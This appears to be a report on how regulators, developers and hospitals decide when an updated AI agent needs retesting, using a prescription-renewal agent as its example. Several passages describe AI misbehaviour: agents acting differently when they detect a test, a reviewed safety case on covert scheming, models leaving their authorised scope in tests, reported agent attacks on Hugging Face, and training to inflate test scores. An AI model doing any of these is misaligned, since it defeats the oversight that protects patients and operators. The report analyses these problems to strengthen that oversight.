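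How the cases were chosen also matters. If engineers corrected the agent after every failure and reran the same 300 requests until it passed them all, a clean result was guaranteed. That result shows that the agent can handle those requests, but it doesn't bound the failure rate on new ones. Supervisors can create the same bias by giving a resident only the patients they expect her to manage well. Giving the old cases less weight doesn't correct this bias, because it makes them count as fewer cases without making them more representative.

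Old and new results must also measure the same thing. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, point out that once evaluators extend a test set, earlier scores are no longer comparable with new ones. The evaluators then have to retest the earlier versions or compare all versions on a fixed subset.

Missing detail in the records can be just as misleading. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that even an assessor who tries to interpret such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A hospital could make the same mistake if it logged needless and missed referrals together as "referral errors".

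The model fails most completely when a system behaves differently because it detects a test. Suppose the agent recognises half of the 300 test requests as artificial and is more careful with those. Only the other 150 are evidence about its ordinary work, so the upper bound is about 2%. If it recognises all of them, the old trials should be given no weight even if nothing has changed, and another 3,000 of the same kind would add no evidence. The hospital would need to observe the agent on real requests, or on test requests that the agent can't distinguish from real ones. People also behave differently when observed, so a resident's calls on nights when she knew an assessor was listening may be a poor guide to her calls on other nights.

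## Rules for renewing an AI system's permission

Regulators and developers have written rules about when a changed AI system needs new tests. Most of these rules apply when something changes, whereas doctors' renewal schemes mostly run on a fixed schedule. The effect of the AI rules therefore depends on which changes require new tests and who decides whether such a change has happened.

### Changes agreed in advance

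In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for a company that retrains its AI model every few months. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new review each time. Under the agency's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

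In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous edition, FDA staff explained how to use a plan. Before each change, the manufacturer checks whether the plan describes the change, and whether it has followed the plan's methods and met its performance targets. If all of these are true, the manufacturer makes the change and records its reasoning. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, which usually means a new submission.

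The August 2025 edition also contains a flowchart for this decision and several example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). One example, which the device design company StarFish Medical also describes, is software that monitors patients in intensive care. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the retrained software can also predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer needs a new submission to offer this as a feature.

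A plan for the prescription agent might let its manufacturer retrain it every quarter on renewals from the same adult clinics. Each new version would have to pass a test on fresh requests, referring at least 90% of those that need a pharmacist and at most 10% of the rest.

| Proposed update | Does the plan describe it? | Methods followed and targets met? | Allowed under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
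| Quarterly retraining; refers 93% of doubtful requests and 7% of the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quarterly retraining; refers 88% of doubtful requests | Yes | No, it misses a target | No |
| Quarterly retraining; refers 95%, but on last quarter's test requests | Yes | No, the requests aren't fresh | No |
| Retraining to handle children's doses | No | Not relevant | No |

The manufacturer proposes the targets and the FDA reviews them, so a plan covers deference only if someone includes a target for it. If accuracy is the only target, an updated system could pass even if it referred half as many doubtful requests as before.

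The targets also have to allow for luck. A version that really refers 87% of doubtful requests has about a 23% chance of referring 90 or more in a test of 100. If the manufacturer tries five such versions, each on 100 new requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 74%. A plan could limit the number of attempts, or require the lower confidence bound, not just the score, to reach the target.

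Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, rather than a version changed under the plan. This FDA rule prevents a device that has got slightly worse with each update from becoming the standard for new devices.

### Substantial modification in Europe

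The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. The provider, usually the company that supplies the system, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified beforehand don't count as substantial modifications.

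An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to August 2028. Once these duties apply, the provider will be the first to judge whether a change is substantial. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system will take on the provider's duties, including the new assessment.

The requirements cover accuracy and human oversight. An update that made the prescription agent refer fewer doubtful requests could therefore be a substantial modification, but the Act doesn't specify how large the drop in referrals would have to be.

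General-purpose models, such as the language model inside the agent, come under separate rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the indicator that a company has become the provider of a model it modified is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't know how much computation the original took, a fixed threshold applies.

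Few hospitals would come near this limit. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts the limit, a third of that, at 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the same model once through 5,000 renewals of 500 tokens each takes about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly two million times less than the limit. Yet fine-tuning on modest sets of new facts made Shen and colleagues' models stop admitting ignorance. The indicator determines who has a provider's legal duties, but it would be a poor guide to whether a model still defers. Abraham and Bucknall add that it mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the software around a model.

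The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, covers more kinds of change. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory writes a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the reasoning has been materially undermined, for example by further training, access to new tools, more computation per answer or a serious incident. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

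These risks are large-scale ones, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. A signatory might therefore test whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, but would have little reason to test whether the agent asks a pharmacist about a missing kidney test.

### Developers' own conditions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. This can include a small update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a significant change in how people can use an existing model. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides. Under that version, OpenAI tracked capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Axios reported in August 2026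 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a full assessment of any model that was notably more capable than the last one assessed. The policy defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also required an assessment. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, relies instead on regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic said it would publish every three to six months. Regular reports catch gradual change that no single update would reveal, but a model can change several times between reports.

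| Rule | What calls for new evidence | Who judges this first | Where deference comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | A change outside the plan | The manufacturer | In the plan's targets, if it has any for deference |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The provider | Through the requirements on human oversight |
| EU Code of Practice | Good reason to doubt the safety report | The developer | Through risks such as loss of control |
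| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A plausible chance of reaching a new level of capability | OpenAI | Not among the tracked capabilities |
| Anthropic's current policy | Mainly the next regular report | Anthropic | Where a report covers sabotage by the model |

Under all five rules, the company that wants to make a change is the first to judge whether it matters. A hospital can't use any of these rules to determine whether its agent still refers the right prescriptions, so it needs its own conditions.

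### Safety cases with an end date

One way to write such conditions is a safety case, an assurance case which argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for AI systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a named update, and four things support it:

- a formal procedure for making changes and reversing them
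- a comparison showing no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks from the previous version or another system
- continuous safety measurements that stay within limits set beforehand
- a record of who checked and approved the revised case

The comparison between the old and new agents is too easy to pass, because an update fails only if its loss is statistically significant. Suppose the old agent deferred on 240 of 300 cases that called for it, and the new one defers on 234, after losing 18 deferrals and gaining 12. McNemar's statistic is (18 − 12)² / 30 = 1.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance, so the update passes. But the true loss could be as much as 5 percentage points (the one-sided 95% bound). With fewer cases, even larger losses would pass, so a developer could improve its update's chances of passing by testing less.

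Lee and colleagues suggest a better rule in another pattern, which compares an AI system with the process it replaces. The evaluator sets the largest acceptable loss in advance, then must show with a stated level of confidence that the actual loss is no larger. If the hospital's limit were 3 points, this update would fail, and the hospital would need more cases or a better agent. The hospital should also compare each new version with the one it first approved. If it compared each version only with the previous one, five updates that each lowered deference by 2 points could all pass, for a total drop of 10 points.

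These patterns are still proposals. The case study, an AI reviewer of bids for government contracts, applies the pattern for replacing an existing process, so it doesn't test the pattern for updates.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company argued that to do this the model would need both awareness of its own situation and a top human level of stealth, and that tests showed it fell short.

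The reviewers asked how long this conclusion would hold. In its published description of the model, the company assumed that if one model stayed below a warning threshold, any others it built before the next scheduled test would too. Barrett and colleagues object that the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve because they also make a product more useful. They add that evidence about one version doesn't guarantee anything about a slightly altered one unless the developer controls changes and repeats its tests. They cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which security software that had previously passed its checks received a faulty update and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

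The reviewers ask developers to state how long a safety case should hold and which events would reopen it, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. These limits should be measurable and refer to a particular version and setting. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "AI model" in the case they reviewed meant the model alone or included its tools, memory and safeguards. Unless that is clear, nobody can tell which changes affect the argument.

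Barrett and colleagues had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't establish whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision, which may be unfair if it was only exploratory. This doesn't weaken their point about validity limits, since somebody may later rely on a research argument for a real decision.

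For the prescription agent, such a limit might read: "This permission covers the March snapshot, with its current prompt and tools, for adult renewals from four clinics while a pharmacist is on duty. It ends on 30 September, or earlier if any of these changes or if a weekly check finds more than one missed referral in 50 doubtful requests." The first sentence comes almost directly from the five-field record of the evidence, and the second sets out when staff must stop relying on it.

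### Three triggers

Regulators can't write a sentence like that for every hospital, and "material change" is too vague to replace it. Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard rated how well providers disclose updates, propose three triggers with different consequences.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark results or in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system fully again |
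| Drift | A measurable shift in replies to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, retrieval, routing or tool access | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger covers the changes that a compute threshold misses. For example, if the provider revised its system prompt to discourage unnecessary questions, it would have to disclose the change even if nobody had yet measured an effect.

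But disclosure alone doesn't renew a permission. The experiments with scaffolds showed that a new tool can change deference greatly, yet under this scheme it leads to full re-evaluation only if it also sets off the capability trigger. Finding out whether it does requires running the safety test, so regulators would need to connect the triggers, for example by requiring a short test after every change of tools. The capability trigger also measures refusals, but a model can refuse as many harmful requests as before while referring fewer difficult ones. Testing it on a fixed set of cases that call for deference would detect this change.

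Any fixed test gives providers a reason to improve the score instead of the behaviour. Suppose an official test covers half the kinds of doubtful prescription that occur in practice, and an agent refers 80% of doubtful requests of every kind. Its provider then trains it on requests like those in the test, which raises referrals to 95% for the tested kinds and lowers them to 65% for the others. If both groups are equally common, the agent still refers 80% overall, but its official score has risen by 15 points and most of the requests it misses are now of kinds the test leaves out.

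Engineers could cause this without intending to cheat, just by fixing the failures they can see. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test cases regularly and letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones, though they don't expect this to remove the problem. In the example, the system would score 80% on a hidden sample of ordinary requests, compared with the official 95%, and that gap would be a warning.

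They also propose legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research, because many contracts restrict benchmarking. A hospital that checks an agent for its own use may not qualify, so it would still have to negotiate the right to test.

### Certificates and staged review

Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a more formal kind of permission in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. With an approver, for example, the agent works alone but needs consent for certain actions, while an observer can only watch the agent and stop it. An outside body would issue an autonomy certificate that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment.

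A certificate tied to all of these would no longer describe the agent after a new model version, a new tool or a move to another hospital. It would be stricter than the compute indicator, and an outsider would make the judgement instead of the developer. Deciding how large a change must be to require a new certificate is hard, since prompts may change weekly.

Feng and colleagues suggest choosing an agent's level of autonomy by measuring how little human involvement it needs to pass a benchmark. The result is useful evidence of competence, but if the tester provides help on a schedule, it won't show whether the agent would have asked for help.

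Utah has tried staged permission in a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. According to a January 2026 Politico report, the pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes others, such as drugs for pain. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system can issue renewals in that class by itself and is supposed to pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

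If doctors found no errors in 250 independent renewals, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%. This kind of review also checks whether the system refers cases to a doctor when it should, because a renewal that should have been referred counts as an error. It wouldn't reveal needless referrals, since the doctors review only the cases the system renewed.

The threshold counts renewals by class of medicine, not by model version, so it doesn't settle what should happen when the model changes. Suppose the company replaces the model after the system has qualified in ten classes. If the old reviews still count in full, the new model can work alone from its first day, without any evidence about its own performance. Starting again in all ten classes would take 2,500 reviews.

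A state could also ask for 25 reviews in each of the ten classes, again 250 in total. If doctors found no errors, the state could put the error rate across an equal mix of the classes at no more than about 1.2%. That would be good evidence against a fault that affects every class, such as overlooking missing blood tests. Within any one class, the limit would be only about 11%. The state could therefore require more reviews for the classes where an error does most harm, such as blood thinners, and let the others return to unsupervised renewal sooner. Doctors would have to review each renewal before the patient received the medicine, or the first patients after the update would bear the risk.

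### A release that OpenAI withheld

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, so the decision was more about deference than competence. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers earlier that month, but it didn't carry that model's permission over to the new version.

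The 2025 framework didn't include scope among the capabilities it tracked, so the decision seems to have gone beyond what those categories required. It also depended entirely on OpenAI. A competitor with the same results could have released its model, and OpenAI could set a different standard next time.

To tell how much worse the new model was than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, an outsider would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, what counted as leaving the authorised scope and how GPT-6 Astra did on the same tasks. Even if the new model had done no worse, its release might not have been justified. GPT-6 Astra left its scope in more than a quarter of the simulated runs that the UK AI Security Institute carried out with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. A rule that requires only that a new version be as safe as the last one would have accepted a model that left its scope just as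 often.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protects customers from one risky update but gives them no new evidence about the model they already have. A hospital that had connected GPT-6 Astra to its ordering system would still need to test for itself whether the agent stayed within its permissions there.

### When full retesting is impractical

Developers who release new versions every few weeks can object that nobody could evaluate each one from scratch. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about four months of combined work to produce a single round of comments. If every update needed that much review, a model might be obsolete before anyone approved it, and customers would wait longer for fixes to known faults.

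Reynolds answers with his rule that an update reopens only the parts of the argument it affects. For the prescription agent, this would save most of the pharmacists' marking time. If a pharmacist takes five minutes to decide whether a request needs a referral, marking 300 requests takes 25 hours. Marking a new set for each of twelve updates a year would take 300 hours. But the correct decision on an old request usually stays the same when the model changes, so the hospital can run each new version on the marked set and compare the decisions automatically. If pharmacists also mark 50 fresh requests per update, the first year takes about 75 hours, though they would need extra time to check any doses the agent writes.

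The hospital can save more by staying on one snapshot for as long as the provider allows. Reynolds also recommends running a new version alongside ordinary work before anyone acts on its output. He thinks the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how broad the permission is and how much the provider reveals about the change.

A hospital that can't afford a full study can start with a small audit of past cases, a trial alongside normal work and a log of incidents. Reynolds accepts this as support for a narrower permission, with rare failures and untested conditions recorded as unresolved. The agent might renew prescriptions for skin creams unsupervised while pharmacists still approve everything else, and the hospital could extend the permission as evidence accumulated. He doesn't accept monitoring as a replacement for testing before use, because patients would then suffer the errors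 the hospital hoped to learn from.

This answers most of the objection, but deciding which parts of the argument an update affects requires information that many providers withhold, and an opaque change to a model's weights may affect nearly every result. For such cases, Reynolds proposes a narrower or conditional permission, and he accepts that frequent updates will sometimes make a use impractical. He argues that the burden of running new tests still doesn't make the old ones apply to a different model. If a provider replaces its model every month without explanation and the hospital can't keep up with the tests, a pharmacist has to keep approving the prescription renewals.
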